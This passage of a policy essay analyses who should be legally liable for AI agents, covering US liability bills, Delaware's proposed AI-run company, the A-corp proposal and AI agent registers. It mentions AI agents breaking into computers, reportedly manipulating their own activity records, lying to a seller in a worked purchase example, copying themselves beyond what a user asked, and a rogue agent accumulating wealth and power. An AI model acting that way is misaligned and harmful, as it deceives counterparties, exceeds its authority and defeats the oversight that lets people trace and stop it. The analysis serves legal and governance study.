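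AI Frontiers accepts that legal personality is probably not warranted for today's language models, and that it is unclear whether legal incentives would change an AI system's behaviour. Letting agents own property would partly answer Rajagopalan's objection that an AI defendant has no assets. But a court would still need a bank to freeze the agent's account or a host such as E to shut down its computers, so it would still have to find the right people. Personality could also make victims worse off, because a company would much rather they sue an agent that owns $10,000 than sue the company itself. AI Frontiers acknowledges that personality could weaken human accountability, and that a rogue agent could use property rights to accumulate wealth and power.

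Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review, objects mainly to the bans' permanence. None of them expires, provides for scientific review, or distinguishes today's systems from later ones. He suggests that a ban should lapse after ten years unless the legislature renews it, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies should trigger a review. Supporters can reply that a legislature can repeal a ban at any time, though AI Frontiers warns that laws are often hard to undo.

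Several of the newer bills also declare that AI systems are not conscious, which is unnecessary for keeping companies liable. Oklahoma's House passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2, and its sponsor said he wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". AB 316 does that without any declaration about consciousness.

### Missouri's owner or user

Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act (*Senate Bill No. 859* in the Missouri Senate and *HB 1746* in the Missouri House of Representatives) would deny AI systems legal personality and impose duties on people. Ohio's House Bill 469 would similarly bar AI systems from owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm. Neither state was on AI Frontiers' list of enacted bans on 1 September 2026, although the Missouri bill was meant to apply from 28 August.

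The Missouri bill makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm the system causes, even if someone misused it. It also requires owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any system that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or safety. D's agent spends money and makes deals with strangers, so D would have to supervise it. Of the American rules discussed so far, this one comes closest to designating a controller for an ordinary wholesaler's agent.

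The bill defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" the system. A created the model, so A may have to oversee an agent that it has never heard of and can't switch off. A is also a developer, and the bill makes developers liable only for negligence or a defect. A court would have to decide whether to treat A as an owner or a developer. If the court read the oversight duty as covering everyone who meets the definition of owner, C and D could each leave the monitoring to the other.

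The bill deals more carefully with shell companies. If an AI system causes significant harm, a court could make a parent company or other key stakeholders pay in any of these cases:

- They deliberately gave the company that ran the system too little money to cover damages.
- They used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability.
- They directly controlled decisions about the system while using layers of companies to protect themselves.

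Suppose D sets up a subsidiary with $100 in the bank to run its agent. If the supplier wins $1 million against the subsidiary, it could then ask the court to make D pay. This would considerably help meet the condition that the controller can pay, but the supplier must first discover that the subsidiary ran the agent and that D was behind the subsidiary. The bill requires owners and developers to notify the authorities promptly after a death, serious injury or major property damage, but an owner who wants to remain hidden could fail to report it.

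### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a federal bill on 1 October 2026. It concerns only hacking and would build on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against it. The usual obstacle under that statute is that a company whose agent breaks into a computer may not have intended it to. MeriTalk describes how the bill would get round this with a separate standard for each role:

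- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent was capable of hacking.

Developers could face criminal and civil liability, and Murphy said the heads of large AI companies could go to prison. Hawley had said beforehand that operators would also face criminal liability and that the bill would increase criminal penalties, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences. The existing statute lets private victims sue if they lose at least $5,000.

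The power to seek a court order helps when an agent is still running. If an attorney general knew that D's agent was breaking into suppliers' computers, a court could order D to stop it without waiting for a trial over damages. But someone has to identify D first, and if D has forgotten that the agent exists, it is hard to say that D is *knowingly* running it.

The developer's standard also depends on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do, told a Senate hearing that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible. He described companies using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). If a court accepted that as reasonable, a developer could have no human watching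 and still meet the standard. A company in A's position has the further problem that B can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Keith reported that experts at the Congressional Internet Caucus panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

The bill had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its analysis. The bill's prospects are uncertain because Hawley supports regulation, which puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted.

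### A developer who pays when nobody can find the operator

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposed two model bills for state legislatures. Both would prevent a developer from arguing that its model acted on its own or unexpectedly.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Its definition of a developer includes whoever "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model, so it would cover both A, which trained the model in the previous section, and F, which bought it without training anything. A could avoid being the manufacturer only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and so caused the harm. Changes that A should have known its release would make possible don't count, so A would rarely escape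 by blaming B for fine-tuning weights that A had published.

The victim would still have to show that the model was defective. To decide this, a court would consider whether a person had a "genuine capacity" to understand the model's operations, direct them and override them in time to prevent the harm. If an agent can empty a bank account in two seconds, an off switch that takes a minute to reach would count for little. This test is very close to the condition that the controller can stop the system, but a court would apply it only after the harm had occurred. Developers would also have to keep records for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

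The other bill, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or that significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer that publishes a model's weights remains liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, whoever runs the model.

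This rule could help even when nobody can find the operator. Suppose A trained its model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and published the weights, and a year later an anonymous agent built on a copy shuts down a power grid. If the victims could prove that the agent used A's model, they would not need to know who ran it, and they would have a defendant that can probably pay. But investigators might be unable to tell which model the agent used, and A still could not stop the agent. An attack like the one on RubyGems would fall far below the threshold.

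Open-weight developers could fairly object that they would be paying for harm strangers cause with their models, and some would probably stop publishing weights. The high threshold makes the rule easier to defend, because few other defendants could pay for a catastrophe on that scale.

### Contracts that shift the cost to the customer

While legislators try to hold developers liable, some providers are using contracts to make customers pay. Dickinson Wright describes an unnamed major AI provider whose updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Such a term can't stop the deceived supplier from suing the provider, because the supplier never agreed to it. But it can affect whether the provider or the customer ultimately pays.

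Suppose D had bought its agent directly from A. A fault in A's model costs a supplier $1 million, and a court finds A 70% responsible and D 30%. If each is liable for the whole sum, the supplier can collect it all from A, and A can recover $300,000 from D. But if D has promised to cover A's losses (an indemnity), A can demand the full $1 million from D, which then pays for a fault it could not correct.

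Both model bills would make that promise void. AB 316 has no such rule, and Mondaq suggests that companies check their contracts, because even a customer that knew little about how the AI worked can no longer blame it in court. A provider might defend the promise by saying that D chose the agent's task and gave it access to money, so D is better placed to judge the risk and insure against it. That is a good reason for D to pay its own share, which it would still do under the product liability bill, but not A's share, particularly as the Future of Life Institute points out that customers have limited ability to test or correct the model.

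The protection in the product liability bill covers only promises to indemnify a frontier developer. If C is not a frontier developer, it can still sell its agent on terms that make D cover C's losses.

### Stronger liability and the incentive to hide

Measured against the four conditions, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Named by law | Outsiders can find it | Can stop the system | Can pay |
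|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Lists A to D without choosing between them | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Personality bans | Exclude the AI, name nobody else | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Missouri bill | Owner or user, but "owner" is very broad | Only if the owner reports a serious incident | Owners must maintain oversight and control | Courts could reach the people behind a shell company |
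| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operator and developer, for hacking | No rule announced | A court could order a known operator to stop | Liability, but no announced insurance rule |
| Product liability bill | Frontier developer as manufacturer | Records help only once a case has begun | Poor controls can make the model defective | The victim can collect the whole sum from any liable company |
| Catastrophe bill | Frontier developer | Yes, if someone can identify the model | No rule | Probably, because frontier developers are usually large |

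The second column is the weakest, and stronger liability could weaken it further. A large company with a public product will probably respond to these rules by testing more carefully and keeping better logs. Someone running an agent from a rented server under a false name may instead hide more carefully, because the more they would owe if found, the more they gain by staying anonymous.

At least one federal proposal pairs liability with registration. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in 2025 by Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, has one title on "unconscionable liability limitations" and another on the registration of foreign AI providers. A supplier deceived by a foreign company's AI agent might then have someone to contact in the United States, if it could identify the company.

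## Can a company run by an AI be the responsible party?

Unlike an AI agent, a company can own money, be listed in a public register and be sued. Some lawyers and officials therefore want to put agents in charge of companies, so that anyone an agent harms can sue an identifiable defendant with assets. But companies also protect their owners from having to pay the company's debts, and a company whose only manager is an AI may have nobody who can stop the AI.

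### Companies with no humans left in them

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the 2010s that American law already lets software run a limited liability company (LLC) with no human owner. An LLC's owners, called members, have limited liability and decide how to run the company in a contract called an operating agreement. Bayern's argument goes as follows:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
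2. That person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person then resigns, and the agreement provides for the company to carry on without a member.

The company still exists after the third step, so it can own property and make contracts, and the software directs it. The software itself never becomes a legal person, so a ban on AI personhood like Idaho's might not prevent the arrangement. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, notes that the argument relies on the fact that the rules for forming an LLC don't explicitly require a human.

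The third step is the hardest to defend. Under a model act that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days in a row without a member. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, because it is not on the act's list of rules that an agreement cannot change.

A court could easily disagree. The 90 days seem meant to give the company time to find a new member, and much of the act assumes that somebody owns the company and receives its profits. The wording also differs from state to state, so an argument that works in one may fail in another. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks an AI agent probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology. Her objection does not fully answer Bayern, because in his version a human starts the company and then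 leaves.

John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, a company that turns legal rules into instructions for AI systems, made a similar claim in *Science* in 2023. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) restate it in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, writing that the laws of several states do not *clearly* rule out a company that an AI agent runs by itself. This is a weaker claim than saying that the law permits such a company. Anyone who relied on it would risk a court deciding, after something had gone wrong, that the company had dissolved years earlier.

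### Why one state could not stop them

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took Bayern's argument seriously and found it alarming. His article "Algorithmic Entities" (2018) is about legal entities that have no human controllers. He expected them to be useful mostly for crime, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, report. A criminal business gains more than an honest one from having nobody the police can arrest. LoPucki wanted governments to ban algorithms from running companies, but he doubted that any single government could make a ban work. He gave several reasons:

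- The law of most countries offers some kind of company that an algorithm could control.
- A company can move its registration to another state or country quickly and cheaply.
- Governments earn fees from the companies they register, so they compete to attract them.
- Officials often do not know who controls a company, so they cannot tell which ones have no human in charge.

If California banned companies run by AI, such a company could register in Nevada and still sell to Californians, because American states generally recognise one another's companies. Californian officials would see a company with an ordinary name and might never learn that no human was running it.

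Recent events in Delaware support his point about fees. In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban called for a state to let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. "First to market makes a killing," he wrote, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" and linked to the state's own project. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, reports that taxes and fees from more than two million companies bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a public meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to that revenue. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the law firm Fasken, explains that Delaware also has a reason to hurry because Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away.

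### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

After the state legislature passed a resolution on the subject, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) formed a subcommittee to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which businesses may try something new for a limited time with some rules relaxed. The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

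An AI agent manages an AIC and must keep a signed record of each of its actions. The company has exactly one owner, called its member. During the trial, the member must be an organisation formed under Delaware law, such as a corporation or an LLC, and cannot be a human. If the AIC has no agent, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

The draft closes the gap Bayern described, at least for this kind of company. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change that. One AIC also cannot be the member of another, so two AICs cannot own each other.

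The member must provide enough capital at the start and add more whenever the AIC needs it to pass the draft's capital test. To pass, the AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have sufficient capital for its line of business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities, including uncertain future ones, by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or securities it can sell immediately. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft does not give a figure. The draft makes insurance optional.

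In return, the member gets a liability shield. The AIC's debts belong to the AIC alone, and if the AIC had enough capital when the harm occurred, nobody can make the member pay merely because the AIC was its instrument or agent. The member is still liable if it used the AIC for fraud or for conduct that it knew, or should have known, was of a kind the law prohibits. It is also liable if it let the AIC do business outside the AIC's stated purpose and knew, or should have known, about that business. Under a separate section, the member can also face claims about its own conduct, such as carelessly choosing an agent with a record of breaking into computers.

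The draft also makes it easier to prove what an AIC knew, which California's AB 316 does not do for other companies. The draft presumes that an AIC knows whatever its agent knows, and that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. But a federal court applying the federal hacking statute would not have to adopt these presumptions.

### Getting into the trial and being thrown out

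A committee would decide who may form an AIC. Its ten voting members include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, along with lawyers and people with AI experience. Applicants must disclose past convictions and civil judgments, describe the risks to the public and explain how they would end the test. They must also swear that they have the "technical and operational ability" to terminate the agent. They can ask for exemptions from particular Delaware rules, but not from criminal or consumer protection law, and the agency that enforces a rule can refuse to grant one. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and nobody can appeal its decision.

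During the trial, an AIC may do business only with other organisations, not with consumers. Before dealing with an organisation, it must disclose its member's name and contact details, its own registration number, the date the trial ends and where to complain. D's supplier would be much better off under this rule, because it would know from the start that it was dealing with an AI and whose it was. But a stranger whose computers the agent broke into would receive no such notice.

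The trial would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. If the Secretary of State had reasonable grounds to believe that a participant was about to break the law or harm Delaware's residents, the Secretary could suspend the participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved. A creditor or the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that had too little capital or was doing something unlawful.

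Dissolving a company does not switch off its software. The member has to do that, and the draft lets a dissolved AIC keep trading for a reasonable time while it settles its affairs. The sworn statement therefore matters, but the draft does not require anyone to check whether it is true. An applicant who runs the agent on their own servers could demonstrate the off switch in an afternoon.

The activity log has a similar weakness, because the agent writes it. Fasken points to the 2026 incidents in which AI agents reportedly manipulated records, and asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. An obvious remedy would be for the member or an outside company to keep a copy that the agent cannot alter. The draft requires the member to keep records for two years after the test but does not require such a copy.

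### Is the liability shield justified?

The legislature had not voted on the bill by 30 November 2026, when Fasken wrote that the bill was awaiting the January 2027 session. The bill needs the votes of three fifths of each house because it would impose a tax.

In October, James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer's administration that the proposed AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, he also feared that hidden interests could use the rules to lock out competitors. He asked the administration to provide, by 9 November, documents going back to January 2025, including officials' conversations with AI chatbots. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.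 The state had earlier declined to say whether it was paying Norm Ai, its partner on the project.

Several law professors are sceptical. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told the public broadcaster WHYY that there is no overall plan for dealing with the damage such companies could do (*'Not putting brakes on'*). David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem". Andrew Baker of the University of California expects the AIC to provide an overly generous liability shield without good reason, but Ann Lipton doubts that it would give its owners the protection they want, according to Jenkins (2026) in *Alternative Entities*.

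Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. She and Nay argue that a ban would fail, and that if AI-run businesses could not operate lawfully in the United States, they would move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Like LoPucki, they start from the fact that companies can move, but they conclude that a state should admit AI-run companies under supervision. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, adds that agents are already trading and that no one is clearly accountable when something goes wrong.

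This reply is only partly convincing. An agent that already trades usually does so for a company run by humans, as D's does, and that company is the accountable party. An operator who wants to stay anonymous will not apply to a committee that asks about past convictions. The AIC would mainly attract organisations that outsiders could already find. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that their incentive to join is the liability shield.

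Supporters can fairly point out that the liability shield is not new. D could already put its agent in an ordinary LLC, whose owners would have limited liability, with no minimum capital and no log. The AIC is stricter on both capital and logging, but it need not have any human managers. Fasken summarises the critics' view that fear of paying damages is only one of the things that keep companies honest. Managers can also lose their jobs, their reputations or their freedom, and most of them have a conscience.

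### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, two law professors and a philosopher, propose a different kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Like an AIC, it is run by AIs and can own property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners must be identifiable humans.

The paper begins with an imaginary scene from 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models, and one of the many agents involved connects the house to a defence contractor's network. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits running the one that approved the connection.

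The investigators need to know which human is behind the act, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They may also need to know which AI did it, and whether the 17 copies count as one agent or 17. This is a question of "thick" identity, which distinguishes one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with its own goals.

Thin identity lets a court hold people accountable for agents they directed badly or failed to supervise. Arbel and colleagues think this is not enough, because the humans may have been careful and still unable to predict what the agent would do. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who murders someone. It may be right to hold Walmart liable if a manager encouraged the crime or ignored warnings, but it would be absurd if the law could not also act against the murderer. They want the law to be able to penalise the AI itself, which was also the idea behind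 Salib and Goldstein's case for letting AI systems own property. But a penalty works only if it reaches the right agent, since punishing one AI does nothing to deter another with different goals.

The A-corp is supposed to solve both problems with a digital certificate. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AIs. An act such as signing a contract or spending money legally counts as the company's only if it carries the certificate. Anyone who receives a certified order can trace it to the A-corp and then to its owners. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a shorter statement of the proposal, adds that the owners would have to disclose their identities and that a public registry would record changes.

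Thick identity would develop more gradually. The A-corp holds the money and computing power that its AI manager needs. If the manager gives the certificate to a careless or hostile agent, it may lose everything, so it has good reason to share control only with agents with the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money and close. Those that survive should behave like single agents with consistent goals, and the law can influence them by threatening their assets.

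### How far does a certificate reach?

Certificates should work well for contracts. If D's agent ordered lemons through an A-corp, the supplier could check the certificate and refuse to deal with an agent that had none. Certificates are much less useful for harms outside contracts, because an agent doesn't need one to break into a computer or lie. The agent in the 2030 story could have joined the contractor's network without a certificate, and the investigators would have known no more than they did. If the agent rented its computers through the A-corp, the rental records might help, but only if the investigators found the right computers.

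The argument about thick identity is still a prediction. It assumes that AI managers will plan far enough ahead to value the company's future, but a manager that expects its owner to replace it next week may not. Limited assets also weaken the threat, because an A-corp with $1 million has no more to lose from causing $20 million of harm than from causing $1 million.

Arbel and colleagues disagree with LoPucki, who thought that companies run by algorithms would mostly help criminals. They think that A-corps would help prevent crime by making agents traceable. They accept that A-corps might move to lax jurisdictions, but expect customers' demands and control over access to American markets and computing power to limit the problem.

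On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill that would create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. The A-corp's proposers agree that personhood without identification would be dangerous, but they argue that agents will enter these systems anyway, and that it is better for them to do so under visible names, with assets a court can reach and certificates it can cancel. As the CLS Blue Sky Blog post points out, the Argentine bill requires such a company to put "Automatizada" in its name and to pay for harm its agents cause, but does not help a victim find out which company's agents caused it.

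That answer is a better argument for certificates than for companies. A legislature could require D's agent to carry a certificate in D's name, which would connect the agent to a responsible party without creating a new company or limiting anyone's liability. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that other proposals could solve thin identity. The case for the A-corp depends on whether the law also needs to punish AIs directly, and whether taking their money would work as punishment.

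### An invented example: $1 million of capital and $20 million of harm

Suppose D, which has $50 million, sets up a company called Citrus to buy its fruit. D puts in $1 million in cash, and an AI agent manages the business. Delaware's minimum capital is $500,000, and Citrus has no debts, so it passes the test. The agent then breaks into a warehouse's control system to get priority for its deliveries and accidentally turns off the refrigeration, which ruins $20 million of other people's food. Assume a court holds Citrus liable.

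Under the Delaware draft, Citrus pays its $1 million. If D did nothing wrong and the shield holds, the victims lose the other $19 million. If they can prove that D was itself careless, for example by ignoring earlier break-ins, they can claim the rest from D.

However, the draft also requires a member to add whatever capital is needed to keep its AIC adequately funded, and lets the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. Once Citrus owes $20 million, its assets must exceed $20.5 million to count as adequately funded. It has $1 million, so D would have to add more than $19.5 million, enough to pay every victim in full. D's lawyers would cite the section that protects a member from the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The victims' lawyers would answer that the duty would be pointless if creditors could not enforce it when the company ran short. Either side could win, which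 gives some support to both Baker's worry that the shield is too generous and Lipton's doubt that it would work.

The A-corp proposal would require a human to own Citrus, so suppose D's equally rich founder owns it instead of D. Citrus again pays $1 million. The founder is responsible for the rest only if she could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Under ordinary owner liability, there is no Citrus and D runs the agent itself. All of D's $50 million is available to pay damages, but under negligence law D owes nothing if it was careful. A strict liability rule, like the one for keepers of dangerous animals, would make D pay whether or not it was careful.

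| Rule | Victims receive if the owner was careful | Victims receive if they prove the owner was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware draft, if the shield prevails | $1 million | $20 million |
| Delaware draft, if creditors can enforce the duty to add capital | $20 million | $20 million |
| A-corp | $1 million | $20 million |
| D runs the agent itself, negligence | Nothing | $20 million |
| D runs the agent itself, strict liability | $20 million | $20 million |

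A separate company can therefore leave victims slightly better off than negligence law does, because Citrus may be liable even when D is not. But it may also make D's carelessness harder to prove. The draft statute defines an AI agent as software that works without routine human supervision, so D could argue that leaving it unsupervised cannot be careless when the software is meant to work that way by definition.

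Limited liability also gives Citrus less reason to spend on safety. Suppose the accident has a one in ten chance of happening in a given year, and a $500,000 safeguard would prevent it. The expected harm is $2 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But Citrus can lose at most $1 million, so its own expected loss is only $100,000. Unless D expects to pay the rest, Citrus saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

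### The four conditions

| Design | Named by law | Outsiders can find it | Can stop the system | Can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern's LLC with no member | The company, with no human behind it | The company, but nobody who controls it | Nobody has the duty | Up to the company's assets |
| Delaware's AIC | The company for its debts; the member for its capital and for ending the test | A public record names the company and its member, but not necessarily the humans behind the member | The member must swear that it can | The company's assets; perhaps the member's too |
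| A-corp | The company and its human owners | Yes, if the agent used its certificate | Cancelling the certificate blocks legal acts but does not turn off the software | The company's assets; the owners' only if they could have prevented the harm |
| Owner liability with no separate company | The owner, usually after the harm | Only if something connects the agent to its owner | Usually the owner, if someone is watching | Up to the owner's assets and insurance |

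A company run by an AI can pay for harm, but it is a poor choice of controller. Citrus's only manager is its AI agent, so if the company were ordered to stop the agent, it would have to rely on the agent to comply. Someone outside the company must be able to shut the agent down, and under the Delaware draft this is the member. The member can therefore prevent the harm, though the company may be the only party that has to pay for it.

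Brensing tries to reconnect the two by placing AI-run operating companies under a holding company that humans control and that bears the final liability. This would help if the holding company had money, but it is usually a limited company too. Fasken mentions two more direct remedies that critics have raised, compulsory insurance and a guarantee from the parent company. In the invented example, a $20 million guarantee from D would pay every victim in full and give D a reason to buy the $500,000 safeguard. But it would also remove most of the liability shield, which is the reason Zeberkiewicz gives for a business to join the trial.

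## What would a register of AI systems have to record?

Victims can't claim on D's $20 million guarantee if they can't find out that the agent was D's. The law solves this problem for cars and aircraft with a register that links a visible mark, such as a number plate, to a person or company that a court can reach. Lawyers and engineers have proposed similar registers for AI, but they disagree about what each entry should contain, who should be able to read it, and what kind of thing should get a number.

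### A register for governments and a register for courts

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a register of frontier models, so that the government knows which models exist, and a separate register of AI agents, so that courts know whom to summon.

| | Frontier models | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | The developer | Whoever the law makes answerable for the agent |
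| What the entry holds | Computing power and data used in training; number of weights; sources of the data; tests the developer has run; capabilities and risks it knows about | A permanent identifier; the responsible person or business; an address for legal papers |
| Who can read it | The government only | The public |

Hadfield first proposed the register of models in July 2023, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. A developer would only have to tell the government what it had built, without passing a test or meeting a standard. They suggested setting the threshold for registration just above GPT-4, then the largest available model, because officials knew least about the models that would come next, not because they thought danger began there. Confidentiality makes the duty easier to accept, since a developer can describe its methods to officials without revealing them to competitors, much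 as it reports its income to the tax authority.

The register of agents is modelled on company registration. A company that does business in an American state files an address and names someone authorised to receive legal papers, so a claimant need not track down its shareholders. Hadfield thinks AI agents need the same. She calls it "glib" to say the user is responsible, because the people who deal with an agent may have no way to identify its user. If the law made agents legal persons, the register would also have to record each agent's assets and obligations.

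Neither register can replace the other. Officials could know everything about A's model without knowing that D runs an agent built on it. The supplier needs only D's name and address, not the number of operations used to train A's model.

### From a bare number to a full profile

*AICID* (2026) describes an existing prototype of a small register, which gives AI systems that contribute to scientific research permanent identifiers and public profile pages. Each entry records the identifier, the agent's name and type, the underlying model and version, the human operator, and links to the agent's papers, datasets and software. A journal editor who doubted a result could look up the identifier and find out whom to ask.

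A register must above all record the operator's name, but not every design requires it. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft that has not been adopted as an internet standard, copies the domain name system, in which one organisation sets the policy, others run the registries, and retailers sell the names. It says human operators are "accommodated but not required". An agent could therefore prove its identity over time without anyone being answerable for it.

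The registry that Arbel and colleagues want for their A-corps would record each company's owners, its public keys and the limits of each agent's authority. The keys would let strangers check that a message really came from the company. An entry might, for example, allow one agent to commit the company to no more than $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. Because these limits would be public, anyone dealing with the agent could check them. Today, someone who deals with a company's employee may have to ask what the board has authorised, and the answer may be in a document that they can't see.

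*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on an agent's history. It proposes attaching three things to an agent's identifier to start with: a system card, which reports the system's abilities and risks; a record of past incidents; and links to any agent that started this one or that it started. The paper suggests that adding the user's name may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure, and that perhaps only the authorities should see it. In other cases, investigators would ask the company that runs the system for the user for its records, with a warrant if necessary.

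Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a scheme that came out of a workshop of 25 researchers, regulators and industry figures in August 2026. It would keep the name of an agent's principal, the person or company it acts for, on file without showing it to everyone. The agent would register with a third party, which would link it to its principal and issue it a pseudonymous identifier. These identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that each business sees a different one, so businesses can't track an agent by comparing records. The agent would also have a profile listing its models, the tests they have been through, its provider, its principal, what it may do and who authorised that. The other party to a transaction could ignore all this, check only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular facts.

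*Agents, Inc* (Werbach 2026) proposes three levels of registration, with more required of riskier agents. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds a defined set of attributes and offers legal protections as an incentive. Full registration adds a bond and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. Werbach would keep the register on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues would not, because blockchains are known for letting people act anonymously and without government involvement, and the registry they propose is meant to do the opposite.

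Rajagopalan's six requirements, as listed by Marginal Revolution, are registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, lifecycle traceability and suspension. She takes them from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. Aircraft rules show roughly how they might work together. The owner enters the aircraft in a register, its tail number links it to the entry, and an inspector can check that the papers match the aircraft. An insurer can pay for a crash, the records follow the aircraft when it is sold, and the authorities can ground it. Of these designs, hers comes closest to covering the four conditions, because it includes financial responsibility and suspension as well as identification.

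### One purchase, from credential to court

Suppose a register combines the keys and spending limits of Arbel and colleagues with the hidden names of the August workshop. Suppose also that D's agent is buying downloadable fruit-price forecasts instead of lemons. Lemons would need a delivery address, which would probably reveal D's identity.

The system relies on a pair of very large numbers called keys. The agent keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that a signature is genuine, but not to forge one.

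1. D registers its agent. The entry holds D's name, an address for legal papers, the agent's public key and its limits: it may spend up to $10,000 an order, until 31 December.
2. The agent offers the seller $9,000 for the forecasts and claims that a competitor has quoted that price. It signs the offer and attaches its identifier.
3. The seller's software looks up the identifier, checks the signature against the public key and confirms that the order is within the limits. Arbel and colleagues expect such a check to take between a tenth and three tenths of a second. The seller learns that somebody stands behind the agent, but not who.
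4. The seller, which normally charges $11,000, accepts. A week later it discovers that the competitor never quoted a price.
5. The seller takes the signed offer to a court, which orders the register's operator to disclose the principal. The seller now has D's name and address and can sue for the missing $2,000.

The agent lied even though every check succeeded. The credential showed that D had authorised the agent to make a purchase of this size, but not that the agent was honest. The spending limit also offers little protection against repeated orders unless the register keeps a running total. An order for $12,000 would fail the check, but twenty orders of $9,000 would pass and leave D owing $180,000.

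The seller's evidence needs a signature too. If the agent had mentioned the competing quote in an unsigned chat message and signed only the order, D could claim that the message came from someone else. Chan and colleagues describe three ways to attack an ID: altering it in transit, creating a false one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine one to the wrong agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with the first two. Preventing the third requires tying the ID to each output, and standards for doing this already exist. If these protections fail, the victim may sue an innocent company, so Chan and colleagues advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

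The procedure also works only if somebody had a chance to ask for the credential. RubyGems had that chance, because anyone who uploads a package there needs an account. If it had required a registered identifier, its maintainers could have asked a court in May for the name behind the attack, instead of learning it from outside researchers in September. The people whose food spoiled in the warehouse had no such chance, because they never dealt with the agent that broke in. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle.

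### Seventeen copies and one register

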